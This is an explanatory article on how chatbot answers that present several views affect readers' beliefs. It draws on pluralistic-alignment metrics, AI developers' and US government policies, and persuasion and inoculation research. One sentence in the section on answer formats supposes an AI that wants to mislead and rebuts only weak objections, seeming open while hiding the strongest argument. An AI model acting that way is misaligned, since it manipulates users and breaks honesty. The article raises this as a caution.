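# How multi-perspective AI answers change what users believe

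## What a multi-perspective answer is and how its effect is measured

A multi-perspective answer is an AI answer that sets out two or more competing views on a question. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude often reply this way when people ask about politics, ethics or local disputes, partly because their developers train them to. To judge how these answers affect readers, researchers can draw on decades of experiments on persuasive messages written by people, and on newer experiments, mostly from 2025 and 2026, in which an AI writes the message.

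### Five ways to answer one question

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot, "Should my town cut its speed limit from 30 to 20 mph?" The chatbot could answer in at least five ways.

- One-sided message: the AI gives only the arguments for one conclusion. "Yes. A pedestrian hit at 20 mph is much more likely to survive than one hit at 30, and slower streets are quieter."
- Nonrefutational two-sided message: the AI argues for a conclusion and mentions the opposing arguments without rebutting them. "Yes, because slower cars injure fewer people. Some drivers object that their journeys will take longer."
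- Refutational two-sided message: the AI argues for a conclusion, states the opposing arguments and rebuts them. "Yes, because slower cars injure fewer people. Some drivers object that their journeys will take longer, but in town they lose most of their time at junctions and in queues."
- Balanced answer: the AI gives each side comparable space and endorses none. "Supporters expect fewer serious injuries and quieter streets. Opponents expect longer journeys and a limit that many drivers will ignore."
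- Weighted answer: the AI sets out several views and adds how much evidence or expert support each has. "There is strong evidence that lower impact speeds save lives, and weaker evidence that new signs alone slow drivers much. How much delay a safer street is worth is for residents to judge."

All but the one-sided message count as multi-perspective answers, which is one reason general claims about "showing both sides" are so easy to get wrong. The two-sided messages still try to persuade the resident to say yes. The balanced answer doesn't favor a side, at least openly. A weighted answer isn't campaigning for a side either, but it can change a reader's beliefs a lot if the evidence strongly supports one side.

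The question has a factual part, how far speeds and injuries would fall, and a value part, how much extra journey time a safer street is worth. A traffic study can help answer the first but can't settle the second. A balanced answer suits the value part well but can mislead on the factual part, because giving equal space to "lower speeds save lives" and "lower speeds make no difference" creates false balance, the presentation of views as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. A weighted answer such as "most experts favour 20 mph" can make a value judgement look like a finding, because engineers who agree about stopping distances have no special authority over what a commuter's two minutes are worth.

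OpenAI (2025) made a similar distinction in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should favour the position with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, except on fundamental human rights violations such as slavery. Both rules apply to the speed-limit question and to most policy questions.

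### Overton pluralism, coverage and validity

Someone also has to decide which views belong in the answer. Political scientists use the term "Overton window" for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) borrowed it for "Overton pluralism", the design aim that one answer should cover all the reasonable views on a question. They count a view as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it.

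Because of the "or" in that definition, a view can enter the window on popularity alone, even where the evidence runs against it. Sorensen and colleagues warned that a badly drawn window could produce false balance. They suggested presenting the support or certainty for each view along with its content, which amounts to a weighted answer, but added that the language models of the time struggled to do this.

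People often confuse Overton pluralism with steerable and distributional pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes the three using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Under Overton pluralism, the reply includes the defensible positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. Under steerable pluralism, the AI answers faithfully from a specified priority, such as access for people with limited mobility. Under distributional pluralism, the AI gives each answer as often as the population does, so a view held by 20% of people appears in about 20% of replies. A system could meet this last standard while giving every user a one-sided answer.

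Wu and Bodhwani describe Overton pluralism with two fractions:

Coverage = reasonable views that the answer includes ÷ all reasonable views on the question

Validity = views in the answer that people really hold ÷ all views in the answer

Suppose a survey of the town finds four views: cut the limit everywhere, cut it only near schools, keep 30 but enforce it, and keep 30 and leave drivers alone. The AI's answer gives three: cut the limit everywhere, keep 30 and leave drivers alone, and ban private cars from the town, which nobody in the survey supports. Coverage is 50%, because the answer includes two of the survey's four views, and validity is about 67%, because two of the answer's three views appear in the survey. If the AI instead gives ten views, including all four from the survey, coverage rises to 100% but validity drops to 40%, and the resident has to read six positions that no neighbour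 holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want the two figures reported together, with paraphrases of one position counted once.

Both figures depend on whom the surveyors asked, since parents at a school gate and members of a drivers' club would list different views. They also depend on someone deciding when two differently worded views are the same. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used a program that scores how similar two sentences are to decide this, and then trained small language models with coverage as part of the reward. On their test of how well answers matched a reference list of views, a model with three billion parameters averaged 27.2 when simply asked for several perspectives and 46.7 after the training. That is a large gain, but the reward measured only coverage of the list, distinctness of the views and tidy formatting.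 It did not measure validity, so the model was not penalized for adding a view that nobody holds if it was different enough. The reference list also came from a dataset of machine-written perspectives that people had reviewed, not from a survey of what the public thinks.

Neither fraction measures emphasis. An answer with four paragraphs supporting the lower limit and one clause on each rival view would still score 100% on coverage. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical dilemmas. Models averaged 0.86 out of 1 for mentioning the values on both sides of a clinical choice, but only 0.61 for balance of emphasis, which suggests they may spend more words on the values behind the option they recommend.

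An answer that covers many views is not necessarily neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues built a coverage measure called OvertonScore and studied it with 1,208 participants. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), the score had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that coverage does not account for the drawbacks of adding views: including one group's view may lower another group's approval of the answer, and longer answers are harder to read.

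### Why developers build such answers

Developers commonly tune a chatbot by rewarding it for replies that human raters prefer. Sorensen and colleagues object that this fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. They also point to earlier findings that language models often give advice confidently but inconsistently, and that this advice affects users' later judgements. They argue that an answer with several views would encourage people to deliberate. Their own experiments could not test this prediction because they looked at how training narrows the spread of a model's answers, not at how readers respond. Research since then has mostly pursued other aims. Of the 70 papers that Wu and Bodhwani examined in a review of work up to October 2026, four tested Overton pluralism against the views of a defined human population.

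In its 2025 rules, OpenAI told its models to present the strongest arguments for each position and to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support, which describes a weighted answer. Yet the sample reply OpenAI printed for "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" is balanced. It gives one paragraph for and one against, and doesn't say how good the evidence is for the factual claim that higher taxes drive capital abroad. The same rules forbade steering users through selective emphasis or omission, and treated refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as an agenda in itself. OpenAI has since revised the document, and on 29 October 2026 it reorganized the guidance around five core values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared that edition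 with the old Model Spec and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, leans towards the balanced answer, at least on politics. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes training Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour, and repeating this in the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that those instructions also tell Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric. Anthropic tests the result with prompts from across the political spectrum, and a model scores poorly if it defends one position at length but gives the opposing one a single sentence. In April 2026 two Claude models scored 95% and 96%. Some other companies' models had already reached that level on Anthropic's test the previous November, when Axios' *Anthropic tries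 to measure bot bias* (2025) listed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%, Grok 4 at 96%, GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%. The test involves no readers, so it measures how evenly a model treats the two sides and not whether its answers change beliefs.

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. Neither principle requires a multi-perspective answer. A model could arguably comply by answering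 the factual half of the speed-limit question and declining the rest.

The order is still in force, but agencies now differ in how much of its wording they pass on to suppliers. In a memo of December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the Office of Management and Budget gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to add both principles to their purchasing rules. The memo lapses after two years unless the office extends it. The General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, has since softened its version in a new contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly been removed, along with the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and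 the government keeps the right to test models for bias and unsolicited ideological content. The Pentagon took a stricter approach a day later. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo that makes compliance with the White House directives mandatory and gives military buyers template contract language.

### What can change in the reader

A belief is something a person takes to be true, for example that a 20 mph speed limit would reduce injuries. An attitude is how far the person favours or opposes something, such as the lower limit. A belief can change without the attitude changing, as when a driver reads an answer and accepts that injuries would fall but still opposes the limit. Certainty is how sure a person is of a belief or attitude, and it can drop without the person changing position. Readers may trust a particular answer or the AI in general, and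 they can trust an answer more without having learned anything from it.

Polarization is a property of groups, so it can't be measured from one person's views. Issue polarization is how far apart people's positions on a question are, while affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Suppose that, on a 100-point scale of support for the lower limit, supporters average 80 and opponents average 20. If an answer moves those averages to 85 and 25, both groups have become more supportive, but the gap is still 60 points. Researchers call this parallel updating, and a study that reported only the gap would miss it.

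### How an experiment finds an effect

People who ask a chatbot for both sides of an argument may already be more open-minded, so comparing them with everyone else shows little about the answer's effect. Researchers can avoid this problem with random assignment. Suppose they recruit 1,000 residents and randomly assign 500 to read the balanced answer and 500 to a control group that reads something unrelated, such as a recipe. Apart from chance differences, the groups should be alike in age, politics and driving habits, so a clear difference in their attitudes afterwards points to the answer as the cause. This comparison measures the effect of reading the answer rather than nothing on the subject. To measure the effect of the balanced format itself, researchers need a control group that reads the same material in another form.

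If the balanced group averages 54 on the scale of support and the control group averages 50, whether those 4 points are a large difference depends on how much individual scores vary. The effect size d accounts for this by dividing the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of scores. With a standard deviation of 20, d is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. About 58% of the balanced group would then score above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the answer had no effect. The other common measure, r, describes how closely two things are associated on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association. For two groups of equal size, a d of 0.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.1.

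A different sample of 1,000 residents would give a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty, and here it runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.

In a meta-analysis, a prediction interval is the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study is expected to fall. Forty experiments might average a d of 0.2, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.25. If the effect varies between topics and audiences, the prediction interval could run from −0.1 to 0.5. The average would then be well established, but the true effect in a new study could still be zero or slightly negative.

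### A message with no declared conclusion

Most of the older research studied messages meant to persuade, such as advertisements and campaign appeals, so researchers could measure how far the audience moved towards the message's conclusion. That measure does not work for a balanced answer, which has no declared conclusion. If average support for the lower limit stays at 50, residents may have ignored the answer, the supporters' average may have fallen from 80 to 75 while the opponents' rose from 20 to 25, or everyone may have kept their position but held it less firmly. A shift in the average does not show whether the answer did well either. Residents who move towards 20 mph may have learned something about injuries, or the AI may have picked weak arguments for the other side.

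The older findings therefore apply only partly to AI answers. A nonrefutational two-sided message and a balanced answer can contain nearly the same sentences, so research on how people react to an unrebutted objection is relevant to both. Estimates of how much including that objection helps or hurts an author's attempt to persuade are harder to apply, because nobody is trying to gain anything from a balanced answer, or at least the reader has no reason to think so. The older findings probably apply best to the factual part of a weighted answer, where the AI states a conclusion and gives reasons for it, as the author of a refutational message would.

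## Two-sided messages and the effect of rebutting the other side

Researchers have compared one-sided and two-sided messages since the Second World War, mostly to find out which persuades better. On average, mentioning an objection makes a message slightly more persuasive if the author also rebuts it, and slightly less persuasive if the author doesn't.

### The wartime experiment

In early 1945 the US Army wanted its soldiers to prepare for a long war against Japan, in case they expected to go home as soon as Germany surrendered. *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949), by Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, reports an experiment on this topic. Some soldiers heard a talk that gave only the reasons to expect a long war. Others heard a talk that argued for the same conclusion but also gave reasons to expect a short war.

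According to a summary that the Social Science Research Council published in June 1949, the version with both sides worked better on men who had initially disagreed with the conclusion, and on men of greater intellectual ability whatever their initial view. It worked worst on less able men who already agreed, and may even have pushed them slightly the other way. Many persuaders concluded that they should give supporters one side and opponents both. This rule seems sensible because an opponent already knows the objections and will notice if they are missing, while a supporter may never have thought of them. If the rule were right, a chatbot would need information about a reader's existing view to choose the more persuasive format.

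One experiment could not establish such a rule. It tested one pair of messages on one topic, so something peculiar to those two recordings could have produced the pattern. Hovland and his colleagues knew about this problem. When War Department agencies asked them whether one medium worked better than another, they replied that a fair test needs many examples of each medium, for the same reason that it needs many listeners. Their experiment also had only one two-sided version, so it could not separate the effect of mentioning an objection from the effect of answering it.

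Their question was also narrower than the rule. According to *The Communication*, a 1970 textbook chapter, they wanted to know what works when the weight of the evidence supports the message's main point. That fits the factual half of the speed-limit question, but not the half about values.

### Rebuttal matters more than the audience's starting point

In *Meta-Analysis Comparing the Persuasiveness of One-Sided and Two-Sided Messages* (1991), Mike Allen sorted two-sided messages by whether they rebutted the objections they raised. Messages that rebutted the objections persuaded slightly more than one-sided ones, with an average r of .076 across 19 studies and 5,624 people. Messages that left the objections unanswered persuaded slightly less than one-sided ones, with an average r of −.060, though this comparison covered only six studies and 1,819 people. Whether the audience already favoured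 the conclusion did not explain the differences, which counts against the wartime rule.

Allen and his colleagues had already compared all three forms directly in *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990). Their three replications used 17 messages, which largely fixes the single-topic problem. Refutational messages persuaded most, followed by one-sided messages and then nonrefutational messages, and the pattern was consistent across the messages.

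Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review was larger, with 107 comparisons. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) restated its main results as an average r of .08 for refutational messages across 42 studies and −.05 for nonrefutational ones across 65. The two reviews probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Still, O'Keefe had more than ten times as many nonrefutational studies as Allen and found a penalty of about the same size.

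O'Keefe's 1999 review also separated consumer advertisements from messages on other topics. Outside advertising, refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones and their sources seemed more credible, while nonrefutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided ones and no more credible. Among advertisements, neither kind of two-sided message differed reliably from one-sided ads in persuasiveness, but nonrefutational ads were more credible. For example, a hotel that admits in an ad that its pool is small may seem more honest but not attract more guests.

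Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of advertising had more favourable results for two-sided ads. He found that they improved people's attitudes to the brand, their intentions to buy and the advertiser's credibility. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, left his data out of their analysis because it sometimes included several results from the same participants, such as two measures of one group's attitudes. Double counting of this kind can make an average look more certain than it is, though it doesn't necessarily favour two-sided ads.

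Even if Eisend was right about advertising, his results may not apply to public questions. Advertisers can choose to admit a minor flaw, but opponents of a lower speed limit will raise their best reason for keeping it at 30. An AI answer on the speed limit is probably more like the non-advertising messages, which O'Keefe found were less persuasive when they left an objection unanswered.

### How large the differences are

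To turn these correlations into something easier to picture, researchers can first convert r into d. For two groups of equal size, the formula is:

d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

For Allen's refutational messages, d is 0.152 ÷ 0.997, or about 0.15. If residents rate their support for the lower limit on a 100-point scale, and their scores have a standard deviation of 25, the average reader of a refutational message and the average reader of a one-sided one would differ by about 3.8 points (0.152 × 25). The table below shows the same calculation for Allen's nonrefutational messages and for three of the comparisons that O'Keefe and Hoeken reported.

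| Comparison | Average r | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Refutational two-sided message instead of one-sided | .076 | +3.8 |
| Nonrefutational two-sided message instead of one-sided | −.060 | −3.0 |
| Any two-sided message instead of one-sided | −.002 | −0.1 |
| Strong arguments instead of weak ones | .190 | +9.7 |
| More evidence instead of less | .225 | +11.5 |

Every row compares two persuasive messages, so the table doesn't show how either compares with no message. Suppose residents who read a recipe instead of a persuasive message average 50 points of support, and those who read the one-sided message average 60. Allen's figures would then put readers of the refutational message at about 64 and readers of the nonrefutational message at about 57. All three messages, even the nonrefutational one, would have persuaded people. O'Keefe and Hoeken stress this because some readers had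 taken small differences between messages as a sign that persuasive messages hardly work.

The figure of −.002 for two-sided messages in general comes from a reanalysis of O'Keefe's 107 comparisons, which involved 20,111 people. The average is close to zero largely because the gain from refutational messages and the loss from nonrefutational ones cancel out, so it doesn't show that mentioning the other side makes no difference. Weighting O'Keefe's averages of .08 for refutational messages and −.05 for nonrefutational ones by their 42 and 65 studies gives .001.

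The prediction interval is more informative here than the average. It runs from −.277 to .273, so in a new study a two-sided message could plausibly do about 14 points worse than a one-sided message or 14 points better. A rough calculation from O'Keefe's two averages suggests that rebuttal accounts for only about a fifth of this variation between studies. The rest comes from other things, perhaps the topic or the quality of the rebuttal. O'Keefe and Hoeken found similar variation when they examined 30 design choices, such as whether to use humour or whether to tell a story. In 52 cases, one choice was significantly more persuasive on average under a specified condition, but in 49 of those the prediction interval still included effects in both directions. An author who wants to persuade should probably rebut the objections, but doing so may not help in any particular message.

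The amount of evidence had a more dependable effect. Its prediction interval runs from .040 to .395, or about 2 to 21 points in favour of the message with more evidence. Only one other design choice of the 30 had an interval that excluded zero. This was "disrupt-then-reframe", a sales technique in which the persuader confuses people with an odd phrase, such as a price in pennies, and then restates the offer attractively. The advantage of strong arguments was less certain. Its interval, based on 13 studies, runs from −.084 to .437.

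These averages come from different experiments, so they can't show that adding evidence to an answer would persuade readers more than adding a rebuttal to the same answer. But they do give a reason to keep the evidence constant when testing answer formats. If a chatbot's two-sided answer cites four traffic studies and its one-sided answer cites one, the extra studies could easily explain why the two-sided answer moved readers more. More evidence can also make a false conclusion more persuasive if the writer picks only the studies that support it.

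Most of the original experiments were too small to detect the effects of sidedness reliably. O'Keefe and Hoeken note that a researcher needs 780 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an r of .10. For an r of .076, the researcher needs about 1,350. The studies in their review had a median of 161 participants. They add that researchers may have been less likely to publish small effects, in which case even these small average effects are overestimates.

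### Why answering an objection might help

One explanation, the discounting hypothesis, is that readers give a message less weight when they suspect its author of hiding something. A resident who knows that drivers complain about longer journeys may distrust an answer that omits the complaint. Mentioning it removes that reason for suspicion, so the resident gives the rest of the answer more weight.

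Nonrefutational messages do not beat one-sided ones, although this hypothesis implies that they should, because they are also open about the objection. Nonrefutational advertisements do gain credibility, as the hypothesis predicts, but O'Keefe found no reliable gain in persuasion. On other topics, nonrefutational messages gain no credibility and are less persuasive than one-sided ones. The hypothesis also suggests that two-sided messages should work best on opponents, who are most likely to notice a missing objection, but Allen did not find that pattern. Refutational messages outside advertising fit the hypothesis better, since they are both more credible and more persuasive than one-sided ones. Even there, people may rate the author as more believable because the message has already persuaded them.

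The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, holds that people who think hard about a message respond mainly to the quality of its arguments, while people who think less about it rely more on shortcuts, such as whether the author seems to be an expert. On this account, an unanswered objection gives an attentive reader a reason to reject the message. A good rebuttal removes that reason and may add another reason to accept the message.

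That fits the ranking of the three forms. O'Keefe's 2002 paper also reports that many studies have found a larger advantage for strong arguments over weak ones when people think harder, for instance because the topic affects them personally. A weak rebuttal should therefore be less likely to satisfy a resident who drives through the town every day than one who never drives. The model explains advertisements less well, because leaving a flaw unanswered does not clearly make them less persuasive, though the flaws may be too trivial to matter or the readers may not be thinking hard. The model's flexibility is also a weakness, because researchers can make it fit almost any result if they decide whether a rebuttal was strong or weak only after seeing the data.

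Eisend (2007), in *Understanding two-sided persuasion*, used pooled results from marketing studies to compare several explanations. A simple model based on attribution theory, which concerns how people infer the motives behind what others say, held up well across the studies. The discounting hypothesis is an explanation based on attribution. The other models improved when Eisend allowed for readers who make little effort. Careful readers seemed to respond to the quality of the arguments, and less careful ones to their number. So the two main explanations could both be partly right. The result may also matter for chatbots, which often produce long lists of points, because someone who skims a list might be swayed by its length.

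Rebuttals may also work partly through emotion. *Study suggests persuasive messaging can help counter vaccine misinformation by mitigating anger* (Ellwood, 2021) reports on research in which refutational messages improved attitudes to vaccines by making people less angry. This would help explain why a rebuttal can work on people who already know the objection, but the evidence comes from one study on one topic.

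It is unclear how much the discounting hypothesis applies to AI. People expect an advertisement to hide a product's flaws, so admitting one surprises them. In most conversations a chatbot isn't selling anything, so its users may be less suspicious to begin with, and an admission would then do less to reduce suspicion. Users who think the developer has a political bias could react more like people seeing an advertisement.

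### Rebuttal as a way of teaching

Persuasion researchers measure how far people move towards a message's conclusion, whether or not it is true. Education researchers have studied a similar format, but they measure whether readers lose a misconception. A refutation text states a common misconception, says that it is wrong and explains what is true. For example, it might say, "Many drivers think that braking distance rises in proportion to speed, so that braking from 30 mph takes one and a half times the distance it takes from 20. In fact braking distance rises with the square of the speed, so it takes more than twice the distance." A non-refutation text would give the correct explanation without mentioning the mistake.

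Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, pooled 294 effect sizes from 76 studies that compared the two and found a consistent, statistically significant advantage for refutation texts. They registered their plan in advance, and 18 of their 71 articles were unpublished, which reduces the risk that they saw only the successes. None of the 26 factors they examined made refutation work better or worse.

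These findings support rebuttal more clearly than the persuasion research does, where results vary widely from study to study. One possible reason is that the misconceptions in these texts have a correct answer, so a rebuttal can be decisive. A paragraph can show why braking distance doesn't rise in proportion to speed, but it can't refute someone's preference for saving two minutes over having a quieter street. People may also care more about getting their way on the speed limit than about being right on braking distances.

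Misinformation on contested topics falls between the two, because people often hold the false belief along with values they care about. *Using two-sided messages to combat misinformation* (2025), an overview in *Behavioral Science & Policy*, presents two-sided messages as a possible way to correct false beliefs and make people more open to the correction. In such a message, the writer acknowledges both sides but argues for one. For example, if a resident believes a rumour that a 20 mph limit would double every journey time, a chatbot might reply that it is reasonable to worry about delays, and then explain why the rumour is wrong.

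In experiments from 2022 to 2024, Mengran Xu and Richard Petty found that acknowledging people's existing position made those with strong or morally based attitudes report more openness to the other side, but they did not find the same benefit for attitude change. A chatbot developer who measured only openness could therefore overestimate how many users had changed their minds.

### What follows for the five forms of answer

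None of these experiments used a chatbot as the author, so applying them to the five forms of answer is inference.

A one-sided answer probably loses little persuasive force by ignoring objections. On Allen's averages, it does about 4 points worse than an answer that raises and rebuts objections, and 3 points better than one that raises them without rebutting them. The stronger argument against a one-sided answer is that readers don't learn the objections, which may also leave them less prepared when they meet the opposing case later.

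On a public question, a nonrefutational two-sided answer probably persuades a little less than a one-sided answer. Whether that is a fault depends on the objection. If the AI writes "some people doubt that slower cars injure fewer people" and doesn't address the doubt, readers may end up less accurate than if it had not raised it. But "some drivers object that their journeys will take longer" is a fair objection, and a reader who becomes less enthusiastic about a lower speed limit after reading it may have understood the trade-off better.

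The refutational two-sided answer is probably the most persuasive of the three, and on factual questions it may also be the best at correcting mistakes. An AI that wanted to mislead could use the same format. It could rebut only weak objections, gaining credibility by seeming open while leaving out the strongest opposing argument. The averages above don't measure whether readers would notice the omission.

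The average effects of sidedness are little help in predicting the effect of a balanced answer, which has no declared conclusion. *Propaganda, Debate, and Impartial Presentation as Determiners of Attitude Change* (Jarrett and Sherriffs, 1953) reports an experiment closer to this case. Jarrett and Sherriffs tested the attitudes of 815 University of California students on a Friday, and again on the Monday after each student had read one of five texts. Four were about the relative value of men and women in society: a strong argument for men, a strong argument for women, a debate between the two, and an impartial account of both positions by a single author. The fifth was an essay on an unrelated topic.

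The one-sided arguments moved readers in the expected direction. Among the male students, the impartial account made attitudes more moderate, while the debate moved them further towards the side they already favoured. If this holds more widely, a balanced answer in a single neutral voice could have a different effect from a staged argument between supporters and opponents, even if both contain the same points. But not every difference was statistically significant, and the women's results were hard to interpret because they too had favoured men at the start. One experiment from 1953 is far from enough to settle the question, and the order of the arguments could also matter.

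Authors also influence readers when they give no recommendation. *Normatively Responsible Advocacy* (O'Keefe, 2006) gives the example of health professionals who set out the evidence on a treatment and leave the choice to the patient. Patients judge an operation more favourably when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die, and stating both figures may not cancel the effect. A balanced answer on the speed limit could similarly influence readers by describing the change as "only two minutes longer" rather than "two minutes longer".

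On a factual question, leaving out a conclusion is probably a drawback. In O'Keefe's 2002 paper, messages that stated their conclusion persuaded more than messages that left it out, with an average r of about .10 across 17 studies. He found no sign that the advantage depended on the audience's education or initial position. Those messages all argued for one side. A balanced answer also presents opposing arguments, so without a conclusion it may leave readers even less sure what the evidence supports.

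A weighted answer can state that conclusion and give the reasons for it. Research on refutation texts suggests that it should also explain why a mistaken view is mistaken. From "Most experts reject this", the resident learns what the experts think but not what is wrong with the view. O'Keefe's paper offers some support for fuller explanations. Messages that named their sources were slightly more persuasive (r of about .07, 13 studies), as were messages that spelled out their arguments in full (about .14, 18 studies). An AI can also correct a driver who overestimates the delay, but a driver who accepts the right figure and still wants to keep 30 has no misconception to refute.

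## How a rebutted argument affects later persuasion

A reader who sees an objection rebutted may later hear it argued much better. In 1953 Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis found that people who had received a two-sided message better resisted later opposing propaganda than people who had received a one-sided message. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire built a theory around this kind of resistance, comparing it with vaccination, in which a weak dose of a virus prepares the body for a strong one.

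### How inoculation is meant to work

McGuire started from the idea that people avoid arguments against what they believe. If nobody around them questions a belief, they hold it confidently but have no practice in defending it. For example, a resident who has always assumed that slower traffic is safer may never have had to explain why. Inoculation is supposed to give people practice in defending their beliefs.

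1. Threat: the resident learns that the belief is open to attack, either from an explicit warning or from meeting an unexpected counter-argument.
2. Weakened counter-argument: "Some people say that slow traffic makes pedestrians careless."
3. Rebuttal: "Perhaps it does, but a careless pedestrian is much more likely to survive being hit at 20 mph than at 30."
4. Resistance: a week later, a campaigner argues at length that slow traffic breeds carelessness. The resident remembers the reply and may also have thought of other reasons for the belief since.

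The counter-argument and rebuttal in an inoculation message could be the same as those in a refutational two-sided message. Unlike most persuasion researchers, inoculation researchers measure the result only after a second message has attacked the belief.

### The experiments of 1961

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first test in 1961. They chose "cultural truisms", beliefs so widely shared that people rarely hear them questioned, such as the belief that you should brush your teeth often. Participants received a supportive defence of some truisms, which gave only reasons to believe them, and a refutational defence of others, which raised counter-arguments and rebutted them. A few days later they read a strong attack. Their beliefs fell least for the truisms that had received the refutational defence. The original paper contained too little statistical detail for exact effect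 sizes, but in *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) made a conservative estimate equivalent to a d of about 0.7 compared with the supportive defence and 0.9 compared with no defence.

McGuire published fuller scores for a companion experiment the same year in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*. He gave 168 students at the University of Illinois messages of about 600 words on four health beliefs, including the belief that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. A supportive defence of that belief explained that check-ups catch illness early. A refutational defence raised and rebutted objections, such as the claim that check-ups for everyone would swamp medical facilities. A message attacking the belief then developed two objections in detail. Some students had just seen these objections rebutted,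 while others had not seen them before.

On a 15-point scale, students who read nothing about a belief gave it an average rating of 12.44, and students who read only an attack on it gave it 9.94. The table shows the ratings from students who read a defence and then an attack.

| Defence read before the attack | Attack used the rebutted objections | Attack used new objections |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive only | – | 10.54 |
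| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

The refutational defence protected students almost completely against the objections it had covered, but not at all against new ones. Two other studies had also found protection against new objections, but in those the attack came two days or a week after the defence, while McGuire ran everything in one two-hour session. He suggested that people need time to think of further support for a belief they have never had to defend. Students who received both defences were given that support, which would explain why they resisted new objections immediately.

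McGuire also measured beliefs when no attack followed. The supportive defence raised them most, to an average of 13.48, compared with 11.30 after the refutational defence, but it protected them least overall against attack. A developer who compared two AI answers by how convinced users felt immediately afterwards could easily choose the one that prepared them worse for later counterarguments.

The defences worked about as well when students read them after the attack as before it. That is encouraging because people often ask a chatbot about a claim only after they have heard it.

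### Replication and the 2010 meta-analysis

Fransen and colleagues repeated the McGuire and Papageorgis experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands, using one truism about antibiotics and one about investing in education. The attack came two to seven days after the defence and lowered belief by 1.40 points among students who had read the refutational defence, 2.40 among those who had read the supportive one, and 2.22 among those who had read neither. The refutational defence protected belief better than the supportive one (d of about 0.5) and better than no defence (d of about 0.4).

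Part of this 0.8-point advantage comes from where the groups started. Before the attack, the inoculated students believed the truisms slightly less than the students with no defence (12.91 against 13.13), although that gap could be chance. After the attack, they averaged 11.51 against 10.91, a difference of 0.6 points. Compared with no defence, inoculation clearly helped on education but made no significant difference on antibiotics.

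John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled the later research in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010). According to Fransen and colleagues' summary, inoculation preserved people's original views better than no treatment (d of about 0.42, 95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.48) and better than a supportive message (d of about 0.22, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.32). On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, inoculated residents would end up about 10 points closer to their original view than residents with no preparation, and about 5 points closer than residents who had read only supporting reasons. The meta-analysis included none of McGuire's own experiments because he had reported too few statistics, so the replication adds evidence that it lacked.

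Banas and Rains found that people resisted objections the message had never mentioned about as well as those it had rebutted, which *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) calls "umbrella protection". McGuire's null result for new objections looks like an exception. He explained it by expecting protection to need time to develop, but that does not fit the pooled data well. Banas and Rains found equal resistance after no delay and after a moderate one, then a decline after about two weeks. They also found no significant increase in resistance when people felt more threatened, which casts doubt on the first step of the theory.

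### From defending a belief to spotting misinformation

Since the 2010s, researchers have mostly applied inoculation to misinformation. They call this prebunking because the warning comes before the falsehood, whereas debunking corrects it afterwards. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, distinguishes issue-based prebunking, which rebuts a particular false claim, from technique-based prebunking, which teaches people to recognize tricks such as emotional manipulation. It also distinguishes passive prebunking, in which people are given the counter-argument, from active prebunking, in which they produce their own.

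Technique-based prebunking is easier to use widely because one video can cover many topics. But Fransen and colleagues argue that it works differently from McGuire's method, in which participants practised defending a particular belief. Someone who learns to spot scare language may recognize a misleading post and still be influenced by it.

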